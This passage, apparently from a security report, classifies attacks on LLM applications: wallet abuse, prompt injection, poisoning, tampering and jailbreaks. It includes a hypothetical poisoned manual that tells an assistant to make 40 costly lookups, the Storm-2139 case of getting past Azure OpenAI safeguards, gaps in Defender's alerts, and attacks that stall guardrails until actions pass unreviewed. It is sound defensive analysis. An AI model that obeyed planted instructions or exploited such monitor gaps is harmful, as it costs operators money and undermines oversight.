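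Denial of wallet is harder to classify because the attacker might not break into anything. The kettle script uses a public chat box to send questions that the assistant is meant to answer.

### The argument for security

The strongest reason to treat denial of wallet as a security matter is that it is deliberate. If the shop blocks an attacker's address, the attacker can switch to another, whereas a faulty program keeps making the same mistake. Besides raising the bill, the attack can fill a service's queues and processors until legitimate users get slow answers or none, according to MITRE.

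Stolen keys have also caused real losses, as the cases from Google and Mandiant show, but the dollar figures for deliberate cost inflation come from experiments.

Shiran_H calls wallet attacks "a common threat" but gives no figures. Microsoft's main argument for guarding against them is that content filters miss them because the prompts look harmless.

Content filters are the wrong defence against wallet abuse because the prompts can be harmless. A successful product also attracts harmless prompts and rising use, so Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's security product, compares current use with the application's past behaviour. What it detects depends on how use is measured.

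Suppose the shop has grown and its assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. At the assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, an ordinary request costs 1.05 cents, so normal use costs $105 a day. An attacker then adds two requests a minute that each make the model write 30,000 tokens, at 45.45 cents each. Traffic rises by only 29%, which a good sale could also cause, but spending rises to about $1,414 a day and the average cost of a request goes from 1 cent to 11. A sale wouldn't raise the average cost like that, so tracking it would help distinguish this attack from a sale. It wouldn't catch the kettle script, because the script's questions cost the same as a customer's.

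A security team can also connect the spending to other events. Shiran_H illustrates the product with a demonstration incident that combines a jailbreak, an exposed credential and wallet abuse. In a real incident like this, a finance department would see only the bill.

Microsoft charges for this monitoring by the token. The list price has been $0.0008 per thousand tokens since August 2025. If that price applies to both input and output tokens, the attack above would add about $73 a day to the monitoring bill.

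### From denial of service to unbounded consumption

OWASP has treated wallet abuse as a security risk since its first list for language-model applications, in 2023, but its definition of the problem has changed. The 2023 list ranked "model denial of service" fourth. The main worry was a slow or unavailable model, with high costs as a possible side effect.

For its 2025 list, OWASP widened the entry, renamed it "unbounded consumption" and ranked it tenth. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* notes that the new version explicitly included denial of wallet.

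OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups together attacks that disrupt service, drain budgets or copy models, because they all depend on "a common class of security vulnerability": the application lets users run the model without adequate limits. On this view, the missing limit is the security flaw, regardless of who exploits it or how large the bill is.

That classification is sensible for a flood of requests and an inflated bill, since a quota helps with both. It fits model copying less well, because someone who collects a model's answers to train a rival may pay for every request, and the owner's loss is the value of the model. Among other defences, OWASP recommends restricting access to the probabilities that a model assigns to its tokens, which makes copying harder but doesn't reduce the bill.

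The entry also leaves out the best-documented form of wallet abuse. None of its seven examples describes a thief with a stolen key.

In the 2026 list, unbounded consumption rose to sixth. According to Invicti, which sells security-testing software, OWASP reframed the entry around "cost asymmetry and reasoning-model resource drain". Cost asymmetry means an attacker can spend very little to make the victim spend a lot. Reasoning models make this worse, as Liu and colleagues showed with their short puzzles.

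Those are good reasons to worry more than in 2023, but they are about what an attacker could do. The higher rank does not show that attacks have become more common. OWASP says the new list draws on thousands of real incidents, but it also reflects a vote. Invicti reports that the votes and the incident data fully agreed on only one entry, the disclosure of sensitive information.

### Bills without an attacker

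Many surprising bills are not caused by attackers. In *Cloud and AI bills looking a bit high?*, Hale (2026) warns companies that their own agents may have run up the costs.

It is easy to see how. Suppose the courier's tracking tool breaks and returns an error each time, and the shop's agent keeps trying. The opening prompt has 3,000 tokens, and each failed attempt adds 350 to the context, which the shop's program resends with every call. After 1,000 calls, the input comes to

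1,000 × 3,000 + (1,000 × 999 / 2) × 350 = 177,825,000 tokens

and the bill is about $534 at the assumed prices. If the provider charged a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, it would still be about $55. At one call every ten seconds, this takes less than three hours.

An attacker who controlled the tracking tool could produce the same bill by returning the same error. A limit on the number of calls would stop the agent in both cases, whether or not anyone knew the cause. The objection is therefore right about prevention, because the shop needs the limit even if nobody ever attacks it.

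Once the agent has been stopped, the shop's next step depends on the cause. If the tool is broken, the shop can wait for the courier to repair it and then restart the agent. If an attacker controls the tool, restarting the agent would also restart the attack, so the shop has to disconnect the tool and find out what customer data the agent sent to it. Treating every loop as an attack would be expensive, because most investigations would find only a developer's mistake. A reasonable rule is to investigate when the cause lies outside the shop's own code or when the problem returns after a fix.

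The developers of OpenClaw, one of the agents in the memory tests by Dash and colleagues, treat spending as a security risk. Their threat model includes an attacker who uses up API credits by flooding the agent with messages or triggering expensive tool calls. They list no current mitigations, rate the remaining risk as high because there are no per-sender limits, and recommend adding them and cost budgets. A cost budget would also stop an agent that got stuck without an attack.

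The paper's classification of wallet abuse seems unsettled. It uses MITRE's code for eroding a model's integrity, although running out of credits does not alter the model and MITRE has a separate code for cost harvesting.

### When the limit takes the assistant offline

A hard limit on total spending caps the bill, but an attacker who uses up the limit can shut out legitimate users. Suppose the larger shop sets a limit of $500 a day. Normal use costs $105, which leaves $395. At 45.45 cents each, about 870 expensive requests would use up the rest.

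If the attacker spread these requests evenly over the day, the money would run out around midnight and few customers would notice. He can do much more damage by starting as soon as the limit resets. At two requests a minute, he and the customers together spend about $59 an hour, assuming the customers' requests arrive evenly. The budget runs out by about 8:30 a.m., after roughly 1,020 malicious requests, and the assistant is unavailable for the next fifteen and a half hours.

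Without the limit, the shop would have paid $1,414 and kept the assistant running. The limit saves $914, but the shop loses most of a day's service. A shop that makes many sales through its assistant might prefer to pay, while a small one might not have the money.

Cost is not one of the three traditional security properties, but availability is, and denial of wallet can affect both. The same requests that cause a financial loss when the application's owner sets no hard spending limit cause an outage when the owner sets one. This weakens the argument that denial of wallet is only a billing problem.

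MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on computer systems generally, has an entry on resource hijacking. For hijacked cloud services, the catalogue lists the impact type as availability and notes that attackers can use up a victim's quotas. It also warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop such attacks, because the attacks abuse a system's normal features. That is too pessimistic about the size of the bill, which a hard limit on total spending controls, but such a limit applies to customers and attackers alike.

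#### A dollar for each user

A separate limit for each user makes the attack harder. A limit of $1 a day allows about 95 ordinary requests but only two of the attacker's expensive ones, provided the shop's program checks before each call that the remaining allowance would cover the longest possible answer. To use up the spare $395, he would now need the daily allowances of about 435 users.

The attacker now has to obtain new identities instead of just sending requests, and how hard that is depends on how the shop identifies users. If the program recognises visitors by a browser cookie, a script can delete the cookie and appear as a new visitor. Requiring an account linked to a past order would make identities much harder to get in bulk, but it would also shut out people who want to ask about a coffee machine before buying one.

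The shop could reserve $100 of the budget for visitors and $400 for customers who have ordered before. An attacker without real accounts could then use up the visitors' share with 220 expensive requests, but existing customers could still use the assistant.

The shop could also avoid switching the assistant off. OWASP recommends "graceful degradation", in which an overloaded service keeps some of its functions. For example, once spending reached $400, the shop could turn off the model's hidden reasoning and cap each answer at 400 tokens. With the usual 1,500 tokens of input, no request would then cost more than 1.05 cents, and the last $100 would pay for at least 9,500 of them. The attacker's two requests a minute would add at most $1.26 an hour. Customers with complicated questions would get worse answers, but most could still ask about voltage. This works for a chatbot that answers in one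 call, but an agent that needs twenty calls to finish a job would have to stop halfway or hand the job to a person.

#### Falling prices

The dilemma might matter less if tokens become cheap enough. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

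If a shop needed no better model next year and kept its $500 limit, an expensive request would cost about 3.5 cents, and the attacker would need about 14,000 of them, rather than 870, to use up the spare budget. But if the shop reduced its limit in line with its smaller bill, the attacker would again need only 870.

Epoch AI's estimate is also for a fixed level of ability, but many companies spend the savings on a better model or on giving the model more to do. By the earlier arithmetic, an assistant that moves from two calls per task to twenty uses about 20 times as much input, which would more than cancel a 13-fold fall in price. The owner can use cheaper tokens for more protection or more capability, and most of the commercial pressure is towards capability.

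### Theft for use and spending meant to hurt

A hard limit affects thieves and saboteurs differently. A thief who hits the limit loses an account he was using or selling, so he has a reason to stay below it or move on to another victim. A saboteur wants to harm the shop, and knocking its assistant offline may suit him better than running up a large bill.

MITRE calls the thief's activity resource hijacking and the saboteur's cost harvesting. The logs may help tell them apart. People using stolen access send varied prompts and want to read the answers, as in the role-play that Sysdig recorded. A saboteur has no use for the answers, so his prompts only need to be expensive or numerous.

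There is good evidence of theft outside research, and PromptRiskDB reproduces a case study of LLMjacking from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue.

The evidence for cost harvesting is much weaker. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced a rating for how well established each technique is. "Feasible" means it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means it has worked in a realistic exercise, and "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. In its July 2026 data, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) rates cost harvesting and its three variants "Feasible", the lowest level. It rates denial of service against AI systems "Demonstrated", and jailbreaks and direct prompt injection "Realized".

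These ratings can lag behind events. The same data lists system prompt extraction as only "Feasible", although a student got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to reveal its instructions in February 2023. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) say in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly, so a single well-documented case could soon change the rating for cost harvesting.

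Victims may also mistake such an attack for a busy week or a badly written agent, and if no customer data leaked, they usually have no legal duty to report it. The lack of public cases is therefore weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for data theft. Still, Kelly and colleagues knew of no recorded denial-of-wallet attack on serverless systems in 2021, and five years later MITRE's rating for the AI version was still based on research.

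An incident that looks like sabotage can turn out to be theft. OWASP's 2025 entry cites a 2023 "DoS attack" at Sourcegraph, a company that makes coding tools. An intruder used a leaked administrator token to raise usage limits and set up a proxy that let other people use the company's model access for free. The surge in traffic came from people using that access to get answers from the models.

An SC Media article produced with OWASP's project quotes the conclusion that "the threat is here today". That is true of stolen access, which the 2025 entry barely covers, but nobody has published comparable evidence of attackers running up costs purely to harm the victim. A team with limited time should protect its access keys first. It should also set limits for each user and session without waiting for a confirmed case of sabotage, because its own agents can already run up the bill.

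## Are the five classes really distinct?

The five names overlap because each describes a different property of an attack. "Prompt injection" refers to the route, "jailbreak" to the rule that fails, "data poisoning" to the stage at which the attacker interferes, "model hijacking" to the outcome, and "wallet abuse" to the resource that the victim loses. An incident can therefore fit several names even when everyone agrees on the facts, unlike Sourcegraph's "DoS attack", which turned out to be theft.

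A strict classification sorts attacks by one property, so each attack belongs to exactly one class. These five names describe different properties, such as method and result, like a burglary register with headings for "entered by a window" and "took jewellery". Both headings are useful, but one burglary can appear under both, so adding their totals can count it twice.

The backdoor that Rando and Tramèr created with poisoned ratings belongs to two classes. The attack is data poisoning when the attacker submits the false ratings, and a jailbreak when somebody types the trigger months later. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the NIST taxonomy of attacks on AI (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), describes such a trigger as a universal jailbreak.

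Each of the five classes includes attacks that fit no other class. The script that asks about kettles is only wallet abuse, the false telephone number in the manual is only data poisoning, and the changed endpoint is only model hijacking. The names are therefore not synonyms, but some attacks fit more than one, so a security team can't assume that choosing one name rules out the rest.

### How four catalogues divide the attacks

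NIST's taxonomy comes closest to sorting by a single property, the attacker's goal. Its main headings for generative AI are availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Prompt injection appears under all four, because the same technique can serve different goals. A fifth heading, supply chain attacks, is an exception because it describes a route of attack rather than a goal.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue follows the course of an attack. Its 16 "tactics" are the attacker's immediate aims, such as gaining access, stealing credentials or causing damage. The descriptions of two tactics, preparing an attack and keeping a foothold in the victim's system, mention poisoning. An analyst can record a theft of model access as a sequence, with the stolen key under "Credential Access" and the damage under "Impact", without having to choose one tactic.

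OWASP's 2026 list ranks risks for developers and mixes different kinds of properties, much as the five names do. Prompt injection is a route, misinformation is a result, and "excessive agency" is a weakness in the application's design that can do harm without any attacker. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes the entry for unbounded consumption as covering expensive computation "whether through crafted prompts, stolen credentials, or manipulated workflows". The new entry therefore mentions the stolen keys that the 2025 examples left out, but it overlaps with prompt injection because some of the attacks it covers begin that way.

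Microsoft wrote its severity guide to help staff sort reports of flaws in its own products. The guide puts prompt injection under "inference manipulation", meaning attacks that change a model's response without changing the model. It has no row for poisoning, hijacking or cost, though Microsoft says the guide may not cover every type of vulnerability. A customer's leaked key is presumably missing because it isn't a flaw in a Microsoft product.

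| Threat | NIST taxonomy | MITRE ATLAS | OWASP 2026 list | Microsoft severity guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse; the indirect form has its own entry under the first three | A technique | First | Under inference manipulation, with severity set by the impact |
| Jailbreak | A kind of direct prompting attack, aimed at misuse | A technique with its own rating | Within prompt injection | Harmful content, without a severity |
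| Data poisoning | Under availability and integrity; backdoors also under privacy | Under preparation and persistence | Fifth, together with model poisoning | No row |
| Model hijacking | No entry; altered models come under supply chain | No tactic of that name | No entry; excessive agency and supply chain cover parts of it | No row, unless it results from prompt injection |
| Wallet abuse | "Increased computation" in a diagram, but not in the index of generative attacks | Cost harvesting; MITRE calls stolen use "resource hijacking" | Sixth, as unbounded consumption | No row |

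NIST's treatment of wallet abuse may contain a mistake. The index of Vassilev and colleagues' NIST report lists "energy-latency" attacks, which make a model use more power or time, only for predictive AI, such as image classifiers. The list of availability attacks on generative AI, on the same page, has no equivalent. NIST announced in June 2025 that it had found an error on that page, so the missing entry isn't reliable evidence that NIST judged generative models to be immune.

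The catalogues also differ on what counts as a security problem. If a visitor gets the shop's assistant to reveal its system prompt, NIST classes this as a privacy compromise and OWASP covers it under its eighth entry, "hidden context exposure", but Microsoft says it is not a vulnerability. The disagreement is smaller in practice, because OWASP tells developers to assume that attackers can discover the hidden context and to keep secrets out of it.

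OWASP now publishes an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. According to Invicti, the nine include MITRE ATLAS and two NIST documents, but not NIST's attack taxonomy. The map helps companies that have to report to several auditors, but the entries still aren't exact equivalents. Poisoning, for instance, is one OWASP risk and part of two MITRE tactics.

OWASP uses more than one classification scheme. Its guide to input threats groups them by the route an attack takes, which puts prompt injection in the same group as the exhaustion of AI resources. OWASP recommends limiting how often each user can call the model, both to save resources and to slow down attackers experimenting with injections. The shared route matters more than the different losses to a developer deciding where to put that limit.

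### Storm-2139: stolen access and forbidden images

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) names four members of the group, which the company tracks as Storm-2139, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Some members created tools, and others adapted them and supplied them to users, often with different tiers of service and payment. The group collected leaked customer credentials from public sources, used them to get into AI services, altered what those services would do, and resold the access.

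Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), dated 27 February, alleges that the defendants used stolen keys to reach the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft's customers run OpenAI's models. The service normally checks the prompt and the output with classifiers and rewrites image requests to make them safer. The defendants allegedly got around these safeguards with custom software and generated thousands of harmful images, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented. The complaint also mentions OAI Reverse Proxy, the program that Sysdig had linked to its first case of LLMjacking.

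These are Microsoft's allegations, although the court did grant orders that let it seize a website the group relied on. The size of the business is unclear. One email to Microsoft's lawyers described a proxy with more than 3,500 users and a criminal enterprise that might be stealing millions from Azure. But Microsoft says suspected members were writing in to blame one another, and it gave no total in its announcement.

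The case is wallet abuse because the group ran models on other people's accounts. It also had the effect of a jailbreak, since the service produced images it should have refused. The complaint attributes this to purpose-built software, not just clever wording. Some would call the whole operation model hijacking, in the sense of access takeover.

The complaint treats the theft and the forbidden images separately. It says that four of the users, Does 4 to 7, made harmful content, and that three others, Does 8 to 10, also got in unlawfully but did not appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's terms of use. The case needs both labels, because "jailbreak" does not cover those three users and "wallet abuse" does not cover the harm to the people in the images, who had no account to lose money from.

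The distinction also affects the response. Revoking a stolen key ends both the charges and the images made with that key. A better content filter would stop only the images, and Does 8 to 10 could continue as before. Monitoring accounts for abuse has a different weakness. The suspicious pattern appears on the account of the customer whose key the group stole, so a provider that suspended the account and blamed its owner would punish the victim.

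Microsoft's complaint cites federal laws on computer fraud, circumvention of technical protections, trademarks and racketeering, along with state claims for trespass to chattels (interference with someone's movable property) and interference with contracts. A security team can likewise make several entries for one incident, one for each thing that went wrong.

### One edited page in the shop's manual

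The Storm-2139 case combined two threats that require separate acts, but a single act can also fit several classes. Suppose someone with access to the shop's knowledge base edits the coffee machine's manual to say that the voltage varies by production batch and that the assistant must look up all 40 batch records before answering. The shop has a tool for these lookups, and every record gives the same correct voltage.

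A customer asks whether the machine runs on 110 volts. The assistant retrieves the page, makes 40 lookups and then gives her the right answer. If the opening prompt has 3,000 tokens and each lookup adds 350, as in the earlier example, the 41 model calls use

41 × 3,000 + (41 × 40 / 2) × 350 = 410,000 input tokens

With about 2,150 output tokens, the conversation costs roughly 84 cents at Claude Sonnet 5's prices without caching, compared with 1.5 cents for the ordinary coffee-machine question. If 200 customers a day ask about this machine, the shop pays about $168 a day for answers that should cost $3.

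This is data poisoning because the attacker tampered with a document that the model retrieves. It is also indirect prompt injection, because the page contains instructions for the assistant, and wallet abuse, because the shop loses money. It could also be agent hijacking under NIST's broad use of "hijack", which includes an agent that does the attacker's task in addition to the user's. Only "jailbreak" clearly doesn't fit, since nothing in the conversation is forbidden.

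The attacker could remove one of the attack's labels by rewording the instruction as a statement. If the page merely stated that a voltage is reliable only after all 40 records are compared, the attack would be poisoning rather than injection under the new-employee test, but the bill could be the same.

Users of the catalogues would also reach different conclusions about the page. At least three entries on OWASP's list could apply: prompt injection, data and model poisoning, and unbounded consumption. Under MITRE's tactics, the edit would be a foothold and the cost an impact. Someone using Microsoft's guide could classify the page as a prompt injection, but the guide's two highest ratings require the theft of another user's data or a privileged action on that user's behalf. Neither happens here, so the guide wouldn't show how expensive the page is.

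Each name does point to something the shop has to do. Treating the incident as wallet abuse leads to a spending limit. A limit of 10 cents per conversation would stop the assistant after ten calls, if the program checked the cost before each one. But the page would still be there, and all 200 customers would end up waiting for staff. Treating the incident as poisoning leads to restoring the manual and finding out who edited it, which ends the attack but doesn't protect the shop against the next expensive page.

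### What OWASP's incident data can say about frequency

Counting attacks by name is difficult if one attack can have several names. OWASP tried it for the 2026 list. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. Of these, 6,639 (86%) had enough detail for the project's automated classifiers to sort.

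Earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement. For the new one, their vote counted for three-quarters of the result and incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is a consensus product, and they did not want one noisy year of data to override the consensus. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry when the vote and the data differed widely.

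Practitioners' votes and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which voters placed near the bottom and the data placed near the top. Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP as saying that "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

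This is plausible, since companies spend heavily on injection defences, but we can't confirm it from the count alone. The count would be low if defences worked well, and also if few attackers tried. To distinguish these explanations, OWASP would need to know how many attempts the defences stopped, or to compare well-defended applications with poorly defended ones.

The weighting alone doesn't obviously explain why injection stayed first, either. Sensitive information disclosure, the one entry on which votes and data fully agreed, was presumably second on both. Prompt injection was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the data. A weighted average of the ranks would be

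0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

for prompt injection and 2 for disclosure, which would put disclosure on top. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than plain ranks. The size of injection's lead in the vote could account for the result, for example.

The count for prompt injection may also be low because the names overlap. In EchoLeak, an injected email made Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data. If a classifier could give that record only one label, "sensitive information disclosure" would be as accurate as "prompt injection", and a brief public description might mention only the leak. If enough records were labeled this way, prompt injection would rank lower in the table even if it had caused many of the incidents in the categories above it. The effect would be smaller if OWASP's classifiers could give one record several labels.

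Public records have other gaps that affect this comparison. OWASP calls its records incidents, but a vulnerability database records flaws, including those that no one is known to have exploited, such as EchoLeak. A thief who uses a leaked key may not exploit a flaw in any product, so even a $1 million bill may not lead to an entry. Poisoning can go unnoticed, and when a jailbreak produces a harmful paragraph, often only the user sees it. False answers, by contrast, are easy for the public to see and report.

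The data can therefore show which kinds of problems reach public databases, and it is a useful check on practitioners' fears, but it can't show which of the five threats an application is most likely to suffer. Measuring that would require counting incidents, including those that never became public, across a known number of applications over a fixed period.

### When separate names help

Separate names help when each one leads to a different action. After the edit to the manual, the name "poisoning" leads the shop to check its documents, and "wallet abuse" leads it to check its spending limits. Distinguishing injection from jailbreaks is also useful because it often shows whether the shop or the model's provider has to fix the problem.

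The names mislead when people treat them as mutually exclusive. For instance, a company might assign poisoning to its data team and costs to its finance department, then find that neither investigates a document that causes expensive tool calls. Dividing last year's incidents into percentages by class is also risky, because somebody has to choose one class for each incident, and the percentages will partly reflect those choices.

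Recording several properties for each incident avoids most of this. The shop could note how the attacker got in, what he changed, which safeguard failed, and who lost what. The public index *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* similarly maps each of its more than 7,000 entries to two OWASP lists, MITRE ATLAS and a NIST framework. An analyst can then search for every incident that cost money, including those that began with a poisoned document.

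The label "model hijacking" adds the least information to such a record. If the shop has already recorded that someone stole a key or edited a page, it learns nothing more by calling the result hijacking. "Model tampering" is a more precise term for a swapped model file or a changed endpoint.

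## Which defences address which threat?

"Model tampering" is also a more useful term than "model hijacking" for choosing defences, because a redirected agent usually needs the defences against prompt injection and a stolen key needs those against wallet abuse. The model hijacking column below therefore covers only swapped model files, malicious adapters and changed endpoints.

The table shows how ten controls work against simple examples of each threat: the planted review, the visitor who wants malware, the altered manual or a backdoor, the tampered model, and the kettle script or a stolen key. "Prevents" means the control stops at least some attempts before they do harm. "Limits damage" means the attack still happens but achieves less.

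| Control | Prompt injection | Jailbreak | Data poisoning | Model hijacking (tampering) | Wallet abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Prevents | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Prompt filters | Prevents | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Output filters | Limits damage | Prevents | Limits damage | Limits damage | Does nothing |
| Separation of untrusted text | Prevents | Does nothing | Limits damage | Does nothing | Does nothing |
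| Least privilege for tools | Limits damage | Does nothing | Limits damage | Limits damage | Does nothing |
| Data provenance | Limits damage | Does nothing | Prevents | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Model-file verification | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents | Does nothing |
| Credential controls | Does nothing | Does nothing | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Quotas and budgets | Does nothing | Limits damage | Does nothing | Does nothing | Limits damage |
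| Anomaly detection | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

### The less obvious entries

Prompt filters and credential controls address different threats. A filter checks text, so it can help against attacks that someone types or plants, but it may miss a thief who uses a stolen key to send ordinary prompts. Credential controls stop outsiders from editing the manual, changing the provider's address or using the shop's account. They don't stop the attack in the planted review, because the assistant sends the stolen order with its own valid login.

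Safety training is rated "prevents" for prompt injection only if it teaches the model to rank instructions by their source. Refusal training alone would not stop the attack in the email.

The shop's output filter checks support numbers against a list of genuine ones, so it blocks the fraudster's number whether that number came from an edited page or a tampered model. The check runs in the shop's own program, so an attacker who changes the endpoint can't skip it.

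Separating untrusted text limits the harm from poisoning because the model that reads the text has no tools, so it can repeat a false statement but cannot act on it. This defence does not stop attacks that use a script or a stolen key. It would stop one mixed attack, the edited manual containing an instruction to run 40 lookups, if the planning model chose its tool calls before the system read the page.

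Verifying a model file does not protect against poisoning, because a checksum confirms only that the shop has the file the publisher released, and that file may already contain a backdoor. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a guide on Microsoft's security blog, recommends hashing the model's parameters and tokenizer, signing the whole package, and repeating the check while the system runs. It treats validating training data as a separate job.

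Least privilege offers limited protection against wallet abuse. It removes some ways to spend money, but the tool that runs up the bill is usually one the assistant needs. Zhang and colleagues point out that approving a tool determines whether an agent may call it, but not how often the owner will pay to resend its results. In their tests, the expensive results matched the tool's declared format and were plausible for the task, so a format check would not have caught them.

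Quotas limit jailbreaks because some attacks need many attempts. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran against Anthropic's classifiers took 660,000 queries. A $1 daily limit allows about 95 ordinary requests, so one visitor would need 19 years to send that many. An attacker with many accounts would need less time, and a quota doesn't stop a role-play prompt that works on the first attempt.

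Anomaly detection is the only control with an entry in every column. It can reveal a changed endpoint if the attacker's server forwards requests to the real provider, because the shop's key is then used from an unfamiliar address. It can also reveal a backdoor that makes an agent run an unusual command. It would miss the false telephone number, which doesn't change the assistant's traffic or tool calls. For every threat, it helps only if somebody reads the alert and acts on it.

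### What Microsoft Defender looks for

Microsoft's commercial product Defender for Cloud has 17 alerts for AI applications and 12 for agents, and the agent alerts are all still in preview. *Extending Defender's AI Threat Protection to Microsoft Foundry Agents* (danielavillarreal, 2026) announced the extension to agents in February.

The jailbreak alerts rely on Prompt Shields, a Microsoft classifier that analyses the content of prompts. One alert is for attempts that the classifier blocked, and the other is for attempts that it detected but did not block, because of the customer's filter settings or because its confidence was low.

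Defender has two wallet alerts for applications. It raises one when an AI resource receives large numbers of identical requests, and the other when the volume of requests and responses is out of line with past use. Neither alert depends on whether the prompts are harmful. Agents have only the volume alert, so a script that repeats one question to an agent has to raise the total volume noticeably before Defender reports it.

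| Threat | Direct alert | What can slip past | A possible false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Jailbreak alerts cover the direct form; for the indirect form, only an alert for invisible characters | The planted review, which is in plain text | A customer pastes text that contains hidden characters |
| Jailbreak | Yes, for blocked and unblocked attempts | A request inside an image | A customer quotes a known jailbreak to ask whether the assistant is safe |
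| Data poisoning | None | The fraudster's telephone number | A newly blacklisted but harmless link in a manual |
| Model hijacking | None | A tampered model that gives wrong answers at normal volume | A software update changes how the application connects |
| Wallet abuse | Yes, for repetition and volume | A few very expensive requests | A sale, or a monitoring program that repeats a test question |

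Defender has no specific alert for data poisoning or model hijacking, although Microsoft's overview of the service lists data poisoning among the threats it covers. The closest alert fires when an application sends a user a known phishing address. anas_hadidi classifies this alert under poisoning but lists several possible causes, including tampered training data, an edited knowledge source and altered system instructions. The shop has to investigate further because the alert doesn't identify the cause.

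Some alerts are easier to trace to their cause than others. Shiran_H explains that when an assistant reveals a password or key, Defender's evidence can include the prompt, the answer, the user's address and the data store that the secret came from. Similar evidence about the phone number would lead the shop straight to the altered manual, but an unfamiliar phone number doesn't trigger the alert.

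Microsoft Defender gives a high-severity configuration warning when an agent's tools and guardrails leave it open to indirect injection. The shop could use this warning to fix the assistant before an attack, but it would not show that someone had planted a review. If the assistant then emailed an order to a stranger, a low-severity "anomalous tool invocation" alert might fire. Defender scans only text, so it would miss instructions hidden in an image.

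### False alarms

People who are discussing an attack rather than making one can trigger alerts based on a prompt's content. A shop that sells security software would get more of these false alerts than one that sells kettles. An analyst can usually identify them by reading the conversation, if the shop has set its alerts to include prompts.

Usage alerts are harder to confirm as abuse, because each conversation may look innocent. These alerts also need a period of normal use for comparison. Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* describes an alert that trains on 30 days of activity and then looks for spikes in ten-minute windows. The alert is rated low severity, or medium in one variation, presumably because spikes often have a harmless cause.

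The larger shop from the earlier example, with 10,000 requests a day, averages about 69 every ten minutes. An attacker who sends two expensive requests a minute adds 20, which is probably less than the difference between a quiet morning and a busy evening. A promotional email that brings in 500 customers at once would look far more suspicious.

Searching for activity at unusual hours has a similar problem. *The invisible attack surface* (Raae_ and Chavarria, 2025) includes queries that security teams can run on Microsoft's logs. One looks for accounts that, over 30 days, make at least 500 requests or use at least 20,000 tokens at night or on weekends. These thresholds may suit office workers, but the shop's assistant would pass the token threshold after four coffee-machine questions on a Saturday.

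Another of their queries is meant to reduce false alarms from legitimate scripts. If an account makes at least 50 requests an hour from one address through one application, and few of them are long, the query labels it "likely automation" and rates it low risk. This spares analysts from investigating every nightly report, but the query would also rate a thief low risk if they ran a steady script from one machine. Raae_ and Chavarria advise investigating flagged accounts to confirm intent, and say that token budgets and rate limits are as critical as firewalls for AI workloads.

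### Checking models cost money too

Any defence that uses a language model adds to the bill, even if it is meant to limit spending. Suppose a second model at the same price reads the same text before each of the two calls in the coffee-machine question and writes a 100-token verdict. It would use as many tokens as the assistant, so the question would cost 3 cents instead of 1.5. A smaller checking model would cost less. The probes in Anthropic's newer classifiers add only about 1% to compute, but only someone who runs the model can use them.

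Ordinary code needs much less computing time. Zhang and colleagues' four limits on tokens, growth, tool calls and spending took a median of 4.4 microseconds to evaluate, excluding network time and token counting, and no text in a review can make that calculation take longer.

A checking model is different because an attacker can lengthen its reasoning. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked guardrails that examine an agent's proposed action before it is carried out. Such a guardrail typically works through a safety analysis before writing a verdict. The attacker adds text to a web page or file. This text resembles the guardrail's own analysis and extends it, so the guardrail keeps analysing instead of reaching a verdict.

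An automated search produced the text by keeping the versions that drew the longest reasoning from one small open guardrail model. In tests on eight models, including the one used in the search, the text made the guardrails' reasoning 13 to 63 times as long as harmless text of the same length did. Six earlier attacks, including ReasoningBomb and a partial reproduction of ThinkTrap, lengthened the reasoning by at most 20% on the model used for the comparison. A puzzle that makes a chatbot reason at length has little effect on a guardrail, because the guardrail inspects the puzzle without trying to solve it.

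The delays could spread beyond one conversation. In a test with several agents sharing a guardrail, one check took more than 12 minutes, and agents with harmless tasks waited about two minutes for their turn. In a test with a coding agent, planted text in a project's README file raised the estimated guardrail time for a typical task from about 2.3 minutes to more than 59 minutes.

#### Allow or block when time runs out

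The obvious remedy is to give the guardrail a time limit, but the operator must then choose whether to allow or block actions it has not finished checking. *From Shield to Target* tested both options on a simulated online shop with ten tasks. Without an attack, the agent completed five. Under attack, it completed four with no time limit. With a 30-second limit, it completed six if the system allowed unchecked actions and three if the system blocked them.

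Ten tasks are too few for the difference between five and six to mean much. More seriously, when the system allowed unchecked actions, the agent submitted a payment after ten of the guardrail's checks had timed out. When the system blocked unchecked actions, it stopped 34 of 55 actions. An attacker can therefore either get a purchase through without review or stop the assistant from working, depending on the setting.

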